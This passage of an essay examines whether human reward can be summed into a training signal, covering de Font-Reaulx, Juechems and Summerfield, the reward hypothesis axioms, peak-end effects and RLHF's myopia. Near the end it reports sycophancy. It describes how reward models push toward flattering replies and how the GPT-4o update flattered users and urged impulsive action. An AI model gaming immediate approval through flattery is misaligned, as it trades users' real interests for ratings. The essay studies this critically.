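Butlin also doubts that we know how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, a very pleasant life must be highly rewarding, even on the experience machine, but it need not be if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward among several. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) compares two theories of the pleasantness and unpleasantness of feelings. In the first, pleasure is a command for more of the experience itself ("more of this!"), while in the second, it represents the thing enjoyed as good. If such feelings underlie all decisions,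 the command theory implies that everything people do is aimed at securing experiences for themselves, which would give them every reason to plug into the machine.

Carruthers prefers the representation theory, partly because pleasure reliably carries information about the adaptive value of things, which explains why decision-making and learning use it. On this theory, pleasure can be mistaken, as a belief can. But adaptive value is usefulness for survival and reproduction, so even an accurate pleasure need not indicate what is good for the person.

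What an AI should do with the machines therefore depends on how reward is interpreted. If reward is a signal in the brain, wireheading is the best life available, and the experience machine also scores well if its simulations trigger the signal. If reward is pleasure, the experience machine scores well, but wireheading does so only if the stimulation feels good, which it may not, since wanting can occur without liking. If rewards are outside events, neither scores well.

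The remaining reason for pessimism is that people may not have a single reward function. Many researchers accept that people learn values through several systems. Suppose one system gives an evening of television 3 points and an evening with friends 1, while another gives them 0 and 2. If the two systems are weighted equally, each evening totals 3 points, and a slight change in the relative weights would put one ahead. An AI would have to find or choose the weights, because neither reward function contains them.

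Reinforcement learning may also describe people badly, in which case they may have no reward function at all. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) questions the common assumption that a few gradually updated quantities both summarise a person's past rewards and drive the next choice. This counts against simple accounts of how people learn from reward, but it does not show that they lack rewards to learn from.

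### The puzzle of reward

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk in May 2026, de Font-Reaulx traced such difficulties to two demands on reward. The agent has to learn from reward, so it should be simple enough to match signals that the body produces from birth. Reward also has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve, so it should be rich enough to be worth pursuing. In a machine, the same number meets both demands, because the agent learns from r by the temporal-difference rule and pursues a return that adds up r. The puzzle is whether anything in people can meet both.

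#### Innate reinforcers

On one view, reward consists of the signals that food, sex, bodily harm and similar stimuli trigger innately. Everything else, such as a banknote, gains its value by leading to these stimuli. This view fits the temporal-difference rule well and is close to Butlin's reading.

Reward is less plausible as the target of a good life. Science and love become only means to innate signals, and if the signal itself is what counts, the ideal life consists of pressing a button that triggers it. Yet, as de Font-Reaulx points out, people regard such behaviour as a disorder and can resist it on reflection. Counting curiosity and company as innate rewards makes it easier to accept that science and love are means to reward, but the ideal life would still consist of pressing a button, since the button could trigger those signals too.

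#### Acquired goals

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), start from the observation that animals have to work out for themselves how valuable a stimulus is. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less again to a committed vegetarian, though its taste is the same. They propose that people acquire desired levels, or setpoints, for such things as financial stability, moral worth and health, much as the body has setpoints for water and warmth. Reward is then progress towards them. If dₜ is the distance at step t between the person's current state and all these goals taken together,

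Rₜ₊₁ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

Suppose a person is 3 units short of the savings they want and 4 units short of the company they want. The straight-line distance to both goals, d, is √(3² + 4²), or 5. Gaining 3 units of savings reduces d to 4, a reward of 1. Gaining 3 units of company instead reduces d to √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, a reward of about 1.8. The same gain earns more reward when it meets the greater need. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that balance among all of a person's goals is roughly what people call well-being.

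They tested part of this idea with a game in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Players tended to choose the scarcer animal, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice restored the balance. Because players earned more by keeping the numbers balanced, the result shows that people can keep track of balance, but not that they seek it in life.

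The formula has an odd consequence for an AI that adds up rewards. If the goals stay fixed and later rewards count fully, all the intermediate distances cancel:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = d₀ − dₙ

A person who starts 5 units from their goals and reaches them collects 5 units of reward in total, while a person who has everything they want from the start collects none. On this account, a good life is one spent close to one's goals, and total reward is the wrong measure of it. Juechems and Summerfield say that complex decisions may be better described as seeking states than as seeking rewards. Barto objects to theories of balance in general. He thinks that learning resembles a search for the best wine, which can always go on, more than a search for a particular website, which ends when one finds it.

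Another difficulty is explaining where goals come from. People presumably learn to want to become lawyers or climb mountains, but if reward is progress towards a goal, something else has to guide the learning of the goal. Juechems and Summerfield say they do not know how people arrive at their goals, and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. De Font-Reaulx adds that a goal like proving a theorem works very differently from a simple signal about calories. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, separates felt desires from goals, which many philosophers treat as the same thing. A person can hold a goal without feeling any desire for it, so reaching it may not produce the kind of signal people learn from.

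#### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own answer is that the mind learns from reward signals, which are simple and innate, but pursues a hidden quantity, "basic value". The signals are evidence about that quantity. Vision works in a similar way. The brain uses light on the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but we perceive the tree, not the retina.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines u(s, a, s′; θ), the basic value of moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a. The true parameter is θ*, which the agent never observes. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ. The agent holds a degree of belief b(θ) in each possible θ and revises it by Bayes' rule:

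bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θ) × bₜ(θ)

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent estimates a situation's value by averaging the values under each θ, weighted by these beliefs.

Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the basic value of a doughnut is +1 or −1. The probability of feeling sluggish after eating one is 0.2 if doughnuts are good and 0.6 if they are bad. If the person eats one and feels sluggish, the probability they assign to doughnuts being bad rises from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75, and their estimate of the value falls from 0 to −0.5. If the agent's model is sound and the evidence is not systematically misleading, the beliefs settle on θ* and the estimates become correct.

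A simpler learner can do without Bayes' rule and use the temporal-difference rule, with the observation oₜ₊₁ in place of the reward. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each situation, one condition is enough for the estimates to converge on the true values. The signal must equal basic value on average at every step:

E[oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁] = u(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*)

Noise in the signal does not make the estimate wrong in the long run. If an apple has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the estimate still approaches 1.

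A simple learner cannot correct for a biased signal through more experience. In de Font-Reaulx's example of failure, the target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and a doughnut −1, but the signal averages 1 for the apple and 3 for the doughnut. The learner's estimates will approach 1 and 3. A person who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories can want it less at once, because the label is evidence from another source. The same ability protects against wireheading, since someone who knows that an electrode produced the signal can disregard it, as one disregards an optical illusion. The simple learner cannot do this, so the theory rules out wireheading only for agents that know where their signals come from and reason accordingly.

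The theory also does not meet Butlin's test. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation. In one example, Kurt pursues holiness, and we can explain what he does even if nothing in the world is holy. But if basic value is whatever a mind pursues, it could be something bad for the person, and an AI that maximised it would then do harm.

### Scrolling, parenthood and the proof pill

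Someone might scroll through short videos until two in the morning most nights and wish they didn't. Innate reinforcers explain why they keep watching, since the videos offer novelty and glimpses of other people, but explain the wish to stop less well. The person may be losing larger rewards, such as sleep and time with friends. On this account, though, they would have no reason for regret if the videos became rewarding enough to outweigh those losses.

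The theory of acquired goals can explain the regret, because scrolling brings the person no closer to most of their goals. It explains the scrolling itself less well. Juechems and Summerfield mention a participant who neglects an experiment to check social media, and suggest that the participant does this to gain social standing. That may explain why someone starts scrolling, but it hardly explains why they are still scrolling in the third hour. They allow that one goal can come to dominate the rest, as in addiction, and that people do some things purely because they like them. If reward is evidence of value, the videos produce signals that exceed their worth, and the person's regret is a better estimate of it. The person can know this and still feel drawn to the videos, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after one has measured them.

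The theory of acquired goals explains a parent's concern for a child better than the theory that reward consists of innate signals. Parents want their children to flourish even after the parents die and can receive no more signals. If reward consisted of innate signals, a flawless false report that the child was thriving would be as rewarding to a parent as the truth. The evidence view also avoids this result, and it explains why a parent holds a screaming child still for a vaccination. The scream is a strong negative signal, but the parent overrides it because they know what the vaccine does. Neither account shows that raising the child is good for the parent, which is what Butlin's test requires. A parent may give up health and career for a child and achieve exactly what they wanted, yet greatly reduce their own well-being.

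Suppose a mathematician has spent years on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone offers a pill that gives the feeling of having found a proof. If reward is an innate signal and the pill triggers it strongly enough, the mathematician should take the pill and could save years of work. If reward is the achievement of a goal, the pill is useless, because the conjecture is no closer to a proof. However, Juechems and Summerfield's formula measures distance from an internal state, which the brain has to infer. A pill that made the mathematician believe they had found a proof could reduce that distance and count as a reward. Under Juechems and Summerfield's theory, the pill is useless only if progress is measured by the facts rather than by the mathematician's beliefs.

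On the evidence view, the feeling is normally a sign that one has found something. The mathematician has a reason to refuse the pill, knowing that it would produce the feeling without a proof. But if the pill also erased the memory of taking it, the mathematician could no longer discount the feeling and would sincerely report a great discovery. The mathematician therefore has to refuse beforehand, while still knowing what would cause the feeling.

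## Can a sum of momentary rewards express a considered judgement?

Whatever reward turns out to be in people, a trainer who wants an AI system to serve someone's considered judgement has to turn that judgement into numbers that can be added up. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the computer scientists behind the temporal-difference rule, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The expected sum is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the hypothesis is true, some set of numbers captures the shopkeeper's wish not to regret the shop.

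*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to expressions in a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning until one knows which preferences all the rewards express together, and doubling every reward does not change those preferences. The hypothesis therefore depends on which preferences a sum of rewards can express.

### The conditions for a summed reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The ranking also covers lotteries, such as a 70 per cent chance of one history and a 30 per cent chance of another. They then look for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step and not on anything before it. If u(h) is the value of history h, and t·h is the history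 that begins with step t and continues with h, the values have to satisfy

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the formula for the return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a suitable r and γ exist if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk. Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

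Completeness requires a ranking, or a tie, between any two lotteries. Someone choosing between a secure salary and a shop of their own may have neither. If the two were tied, an extra £200 a year on the salary would make them prefer it, but often it doesn't.

Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. Suppose someone chooses the better-paid of two jobs, unless the difference in pay is below £1,000, in which case they choose the one with the shorter commute. Job A pays £30,000 with a 10-minute commute, job B £30,600 with 20 minutes, and job C £31,200 with 30 minutes. This person prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers C to A because C pays £1,200 more.

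Under the independence axiom, a person who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Many people break this axiom in a pattern known as the Allais paradox. They prefer a guaranteed £3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000. But when both chances are a quarter as large, they prefer a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite the paradox as a sign that the axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals.

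The continuity axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A parent who would accept no risk to a child's life, however small, to save £10 violates this axiom. Most parents do accept small risks of this kind, for example by driving a child across town to a cheaper supermarket.

Bowling and colleagues added the axiom of temporal γ-indifference, which deals with time. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in value between them may change only by the factor γ(t):

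u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Since γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, an earlier step can shrink a preference but can't reverse it. A person who usually likes curry better than pasta for dinner, but wants pasta after a curry lunch, breaks the axiom. So does someone who cares which of two things is delayed. Suppose a coin toss decides between a wonderful holiday and a dull one, and one of the two must start with a day of waiting at the airport. If γ is 1 for that day, the person has to be indifferent about which holiday it delays to satisfy the axiom.

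Psychologists have shown many times that people's choices break the axioms of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a muddled choice does not show that the goal is muddled. This reply works well for the three jobs, because most people who saw the circle in their preferences would want to remove it. It works less well for the two meals, because wanting variety is not a mistake, and an assistant that planned curry twice a day for someone who wanted variety would serve them badly.

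### Aims that depend on the past

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that no Markov reward can express some tasks. Its simplest example is an agent that moves around a grid and should always go in the same direction, though any direction will do. The agent's state is its position, so the reward for moving left from a square cannot depend on whether the agent was already moving left. As a result, no reward makes the four policies that always go in one direction better than all the others.

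Abel and colleagues also give an example with only two states. In an everyday version, a person wants to spend one evening of the weekend out and the other at home, in either order. Let the rewards be *a* for going out on Saturday, *b* for staying in on Saturday, *c* for going out on Sunday and *d* for staying in on Sunday. The two good weekends score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, while the two bad ones score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair has the same total, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the good weekends can't both score higher than both bad ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies *c* and *d* by the same factor.

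Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not a sample of human aims, but the result shows that the two examples are not isolated cases.

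The problem can be solved by including relevant past events in the state. If Sunday's state includes what the person did on Saturday, a reward of 1 for doing the other thing is enough. On the grid, the state can include the last direction, and each turn can lose a point. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case involving risk. Someone first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between 0 and 1, and cares strongly about keeping the total steady. The right choice is the opposite of the first number, so the person has to remember that number.

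A preference about something that never happens is harder to express as a sum of rewards. Many people want friends who would stand by them through a serious illness, even if that illness never comes. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that two policies that lead to the same histories are equally good.

### When moments can be added

The same questions arise about human experience. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) set out conditions under which one may add up the moments of an episode, such as a holiday or a medical procedure. They call the pleasure or pain of a moment its instant utility, and want to derive the episode's total utility from a continuous record of instant utility.

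One condition is that adding a period that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant leaves the total unchanged. Another is that making any moment better never lowers the total. The most demanding condition, separability, is that replacing one part of an episode with a better part must improve the whole, whatever comes before and after. Together these conditions imply that total utility is the sum over time of some function of how good each moment feels. If equal differences in the ratings also represent equal differences in feeling, one can add up the ratings themselves.

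The order and date of the moments then make no difference. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin defend this neutrality about time by pointing out that a person decides on a particular day, from which next year looks distant, whereas the total quality of an experience is not tied to any day. They add that discounting favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits. An AI system with a discount factor below 1 therefore does not use their sum, even if its rewards measure feeling perfectly.

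Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin defend separability by arguing that one should add up feelings, not activities. In an example from the same article, a person's choice between a strenuous walk and a book in the afternoon depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer, which makes separability look false. But a walk after tennis gets a low rating because the person is tired, so the rating already includes the effect of the morning. The same argument would apply to the second curry.

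This defence is demanding because it requires the ratings to include every effect that one moment has on another. *Back to Kahneman* argues that it may be hard to find episodes that are completely measured and independent of the episodes around them. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with both separability and neutrality about time. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin themselves limit the theory to cases in which someone has already decided that the quality of experience is what matters.

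### The peak, the end and the missing minutes

People do not judge a past episode by adding up its moments. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C. Most found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. The students then had to choose one trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

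They also reported their discomfort throughout, on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it was almost the same in both trials (8.4 and 8.3), and it fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous reports, 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial.

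The results fit the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last. They also show duration neglect, since the length of the episode hardly affected the judgement. Suppose two people rate their discomfort every five minutes, one as 2, 5 and 8 and the other as 2, 5, 8 and 4. The second person suffered more in total (19 against 15) but has a lower peak-end average (6 against 8). In an earlier study, people who read these two series judged the longer one much less unpleasant.

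Kahneman and colleagues regard the students' choice as a mistake. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use this knowledge, and none mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe other experiments in which people compared written records of a long and a short trial side by side, and almost all chose the short one. A preference that disappears when people can see the relevant facts is poor evidence of reflective satisfaction.

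The finding also matters for training AI systems on later ratings, because people don't necessarily think carefully before giving them. In a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after half of the procedures. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often milder than what came before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did. An assistant trained on such memories could raise its score by ending a long, useless conversation warmly. However, these experiments covered brief episodes in which people were passive, and judgements about a career or a marriage may not follow the same rule.

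### The order of events in a life

Even after reflection, people sometimes judge a life by more than the sum of its moments. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman compares two lives with the same total of momentary well-being. One begins badly and reaches success through hard work, while the other begins with privilege and ends in deprivation. Most people think the improving life is better, and still think so after learning that the totals are equal.

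Giving later years more weight cannot explain this, as another of Velleman's examples shows. *Sensory Welfare Hedonism*, a set of MIT course notes, quotes the example, in which two lives each contain ten years of marital strife followed by contentment. In one life the person regards the bad years as a dead loss, and in the other as the foundation of the later happiness. The bad years come first in both lives and feel equally bad, so weighting early and late years differently cannot distinguish the two lives. According to Velleman, the value of a period depends on how its events are related, much as the meaning of an event in a novel depends on the plot.

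Hersch and Weltman reply in *A new well-being atomism* that the value of a life depends solely on the value of its moments, and that a good enough account of those moments can capture what Velleman has in mind. For example, a quiet evening in the lasting marriage might be better than an equally pleasant evening in a new one, because the couple's understanding of what they came through is part of the evening. In that case, adding up the value of moments could still give the value of a life, but a rating of how pleasant each moment felt would be the wrong number to add.

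A small example shows what is at stake for an AI system. Suppose that a person rates five days 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and that another week contains the same days in reverse. Both weeks add up to 30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rising week scores

2 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 6 + 0.729 × 8 + 0.6561 × 10 = 22.9

and the falling week scores 26.3. Many people prefer the rising week, and experiments have found similar preferences for pay that grows, holidays that get better and pain that eases. The plain sum misses this preference, and discounting reverses it.

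A discount factor above 1 would put the rising week ahead. At 1.1, the rising week scores 38.9 and the other 34.3. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) allows such factors. It shows that if the past never changes how a person ranks the possible futures, each step needs only a reward and a positive multiplier for everything after it. But if the multiplier is always above 1, any pleasure becomes more valuable the longer it is delayed, so someone who followed the rule would keep putting off opening the good wine. Such a multiplier would not distinguish between the two marriages either.

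### One reward at the end

A more general repair is to give no reward during the week and a single reward at the end, equal to the person's judgement of the whole week. Suppose the person considers both weeks carefully and gives the rising one 8 and the falling one 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 5.2 and 3.3, so the week the person judged better has the higher return. The person can take account of anything, including how the days are related, so the same method could handle Velleman's example of the marriages.

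For this reward to be Markov, the state must include the history, because the last day's rating alone does not determine whether that evening's reward should be 8 or 5. Once the state contains all the earlier days, the judgement can also be spread over the week as daily rewards. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) does this for whole answers by language models, giving each step the change in the overall score as its reward. If the person's running judgement of the rising week is 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the daily rewards are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. If the judgement of the falling week is 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, the rewards are 9 and then −1 four times, which add up to 5. The totals match the final judgements only if later rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.8, the falling week scores 6.6 and the rising week 4.9.

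The memory can become enormous. If each day gets a whole number from 0 to 10, there are 161,051 possible five-day weeks and more than 10³¹ possible months. Abel and colleagues doubt for this reason that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning. But the memory can often be much smaller. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest memory that a given set of preferences needs, under certain conditions. Two histories can share an entry in the memory if they end in the same present situation, the person values each possible continuation the same after one history as after the other, and this remains true after each further step.

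By this test, someone who judges a month by the peak-end rule must remember only the highest rating so far and the latest one, which makes at most 121 combinations. Someone who judges a marriage by what the couple learned from their quarrels must remember far more. A language model's state already includes the conversation so far, but not the next six months of the shopkeeper's life.

Discounting also reduces the weight of a delayed reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 at step 300 has a present weight of 10 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.49. A system that could earn either this reward or an immediate reward of 1 would take the immediate one, which in the shopkeeper's case might mean praising the plan. The trainer can prevent this by raising the discount factor to 0.999, which gives the late reward a present weight of 7.4, or by making the late reward about 20 times as large, which raises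 its present weight to about 10.

Neither adjustment solves the credit assignment problem of working out which of the 300 actions led to the late reward. Methods for learning from late signals are designed to make that easier.

### Goods that resist a single scale

A final reward can express any judgement that comes as a number, but some people may have no such number to give. Abel and colleagues discuss this objection, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Happiness and justice may be impossible to compare, and there is no clear common unit for measuring a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Chang remarks that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. The shopkeeper might likewise have no common unit for the savings that the shop used up and the skills that it taught.

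A defender of reward can answer that an assistant has to give some reply, and that any reply will favour one good over the other. On this view, the trainer may as well fill the gaps in the person's ranking with numbers consistent with the rest of it. Doing so contradicts nothing in the ranking, but it settles a question that the person left open. If the skills count for 5.0 and the savings for 5.1, a system that maximises reward will steer every similar user towards saving, as firmly as if they had all asked it to.

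Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, propose keeping several rewards separate, as a vector. They are responding to David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, who hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose one plan gives a person 10 units of income and no family time, another gives 10 units of family time and no income, and a third gives 4 units of each. If income has weight w and family time has weight 1 − w, the compromise always scores 4 and at least one of the other plans scores 5 or more. No weights will select the compromise, although many people would choose it.

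This objection applies to weighted sums more than to single numbers. A trainer could wait until the end and use the smaller of the two totals as the reward. The compromise would then earn 4 and the extreme plans 0, provided that the state included both totals. However, if someone gives safety strict priority over any amount of money, and both can vary continuously, no single number can represent the ranking. This ranking violates the continuity axiom, as did that of the parent with the £10 saving.

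Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose someone wants as much fun as possible in an evening, subject to an expected seven hours of sleep. A dinner offers 3 units of fun and seven hours of sleep, and a party offers 5 units and six hours, so the person picks the dinner. Now suppose there is an even chance of a storm, which would keep the person at home with no fun and eight hours of sleep. The party then offers an expected seven hours of sleep and 2.5 units of fun, against 1.5 for the dinner, so the person picks the party. The storm reverses the choice even though it doesn't change what either evening would be like if it went ahead. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals of this kind violate the independence axiom. They accept that vectors of rewards can express more than single rewards, but point out that the additional goals always violate at least one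 axiom. The goal seems to be at fault in the storm example, but a refusal to trade safety for money is easier to defend.

Using several rewards also has practical advantages. According to Vamplew and colleagues, a system with separate scores can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, explain which trade-off it made, and refer a decision to a person when it is unsure which trade-off they would want. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the idea to systems that learn from people's comparisons. However, someone still has to decide how the scores bear on the choice between plans. An assistant can leave that decision to the shopkeeper by showing how much savings and independence they would give up under each plan, but during training the developer has to decide.

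### Expression, measurement and learning

A considered judgement is hard to express as a sum of momentary rewards in a few cases: when a person has no ranking at all, when one good takes strict priority over another, and when a preference concerns things that never happen. Rewards can express preferences about order, variety or the story of a life if the state includes enough of the past. For these preferences, obtaining the right reward values and learning from them is harder than expressing the preferences as rewards.

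Bowling and colleagues describe a procedure for obtaining the numbers from someone whose preferences obey the axioms. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best, then finds, for each one, the lottery between the best and the worst that the person considers exactly as good. To place the rising week on this scale, one might ask whether the person would prefer that week for certain or a 70 per cent chance of the best week they can imagine and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, and then adjust the odds until the two options seem equally good. The procedure is quick when there are few possible steps to compare. Real people who break independence, as in the Allais paradox, may give inconsistent answers, and few could say what chance of ruin would be exactly as bad as a failed shop.

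Simple ratings are easier to collect but carry the biases of memory. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, so that duration is given its proper weight. This could correct a person's memory of time spent in cold water, but it would not help with a marriage, where the person's view of how the years fit together is part of what one wants to measure.

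Even a perfect measurement would be difficult for a training system to learn from. The shopkeeper can give a careful and well-informed verdict after six months, but it is a single number, and the rent, the weather and the shopkeeper's own decisions affected it as well as the advice. The system would need verdicts from many other people before it could tell how much the advice had contributed.

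## Immediate approval as a measure of benefit

The shopkeeper's verdict after six months would be valuable evidence about the advice, but developers need a very large number of judgements to train an assistant and can't wait six months for each one. They usually ask for a judgement as soon as the model has answered. How well this serves users depends on how often the answers they immediately approve of also benefit them.

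### How a choice becomes a reward

RLHF starts with a prompt, such as a request for an opinion on the plan for the furniture shop. The model writes two answers, and a person, often a paid worker with detailed instructions on what to prioritise, picks the better one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes several versions of this step. Some developers have had workers rank a group of answers, or score at least six answers from 1 to 5 before ranking them. Developers then usually convert the results into pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. A pair records which answer won but not by how much, so one worker's slight preference for the answer praising the plan counts as much as another's choice to reject it because they thought the praise would ruin somebody.

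The reward model turns many such choices into scores. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for predicting which of two items a judge will prefer. In the version given by *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than 0, and

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

One can write each strength as e to the power of a score r, which can be any number. If d is the difference between the two scores, rᵢ − rⱼ, the formula becomes

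P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Only the difference between two answers' scores affects their chances of winning, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent chance.

The reward model is usually a language model with a modified final layer that outputs a single score. Training adjusts it to make the workers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair it reduces a loss, which in the notation above is the one found in *HPS* (2025):

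loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the encouraging reply a score of 1.2 and the candid reply 0.2. If a worker chose the encouraging reply, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the worker chose the candid reply, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores together almost three times as strongly. With many workers, the scores settle where the model's predictions match the workers' choices, so a lead of 1 means that about 73 in 100 workers preferred the encouraging reply.

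The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. In the simplest method, with a learning rate of 1 and only these two replies, each update changes the log-odds of the encouraging reply by 2p(1 − p)d, where p is the reply's current probability and the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the two replies start out equally likely, the encouraging reply's probability rises to 62 per cent after one update, 73 per cent after two and 80 per cent after three. Developers use more cautious methods, but these also make the encouraging reply more likely. Without a constraint on how far the model can change, it ends up encouraging nearly everyone, although 27 workers in 100 preferred candour.

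Lambert and colleagues note that the reward arrives once, after the finished answer, and that the discount factor is 1. That factor would give later rewards full weight, but the horizon ends with the answer, so the shopkeeper's later regret is never counted. The worker chooses before anyone has acted on the advice, and usually isn't the person who will act on it. A worker who has run a business may foresee the failure and choose the candid reply, but the reward then reflects only the worker's prediction of the consequences.

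### The charge of short-sightedness

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this neglect of later consequences "alignment myopia". They argue that training on comparisons and ratings assumes people's preferences in the moment are a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. But these preferences lean towards immediate satisfaction. People also return to the same assistants for months, for study, work and company, so the small effects of each conversation can add up.

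Denton and colleagues look for such effects in four areas: thinking, relationships, emotional life, and people's sense of who they are and what they can do. In each, they find early benefits that are easily captured by ratings, and possible later harms that are not. For example, people may value a companion that comforts them at any hour, but lose patience with friends who are sometimes busy or angry. Some of the evidence comes from long studies, including a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made them more productive, and then their expertise gradually eroded. Other parts of the argument are more speculative, such as the worry that people who learn less will also contribute less to shared knowledge.

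Training with a short horizon is likely to cause harm when the same feature of an answer raises its rating and lowers its later benefit, as flattery might. If ratings had no connection with later consequences, such training would only leave those consequences to chance. Denton and colleagues do not think immediate and long-term benefit always conflict. They mention that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can make a person more confident in the real one, and they want training methods to identify where the two kinds of benefit go together.

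They also stress that training is not the only cause of the harms they describe. If AI makes workers faster, employers may expect more work from them. No change in the reward would prevent a translator's skill from losing its market value. Long-term effects are also hard to trace to a model's behaviour, because so much else happens in people's lives. If heavy users of an assistant are unhappy, RLHF is not necessarily the cause.

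Replacing the human judges would not necessarily remove the short-sightedness. Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, depends less on people's preferences, but Denton and colleagues point out that it still generally judges answers one at a time.

### The GPT‑4o update

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It completed the release the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI later wrote that the model had flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday evening the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

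The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

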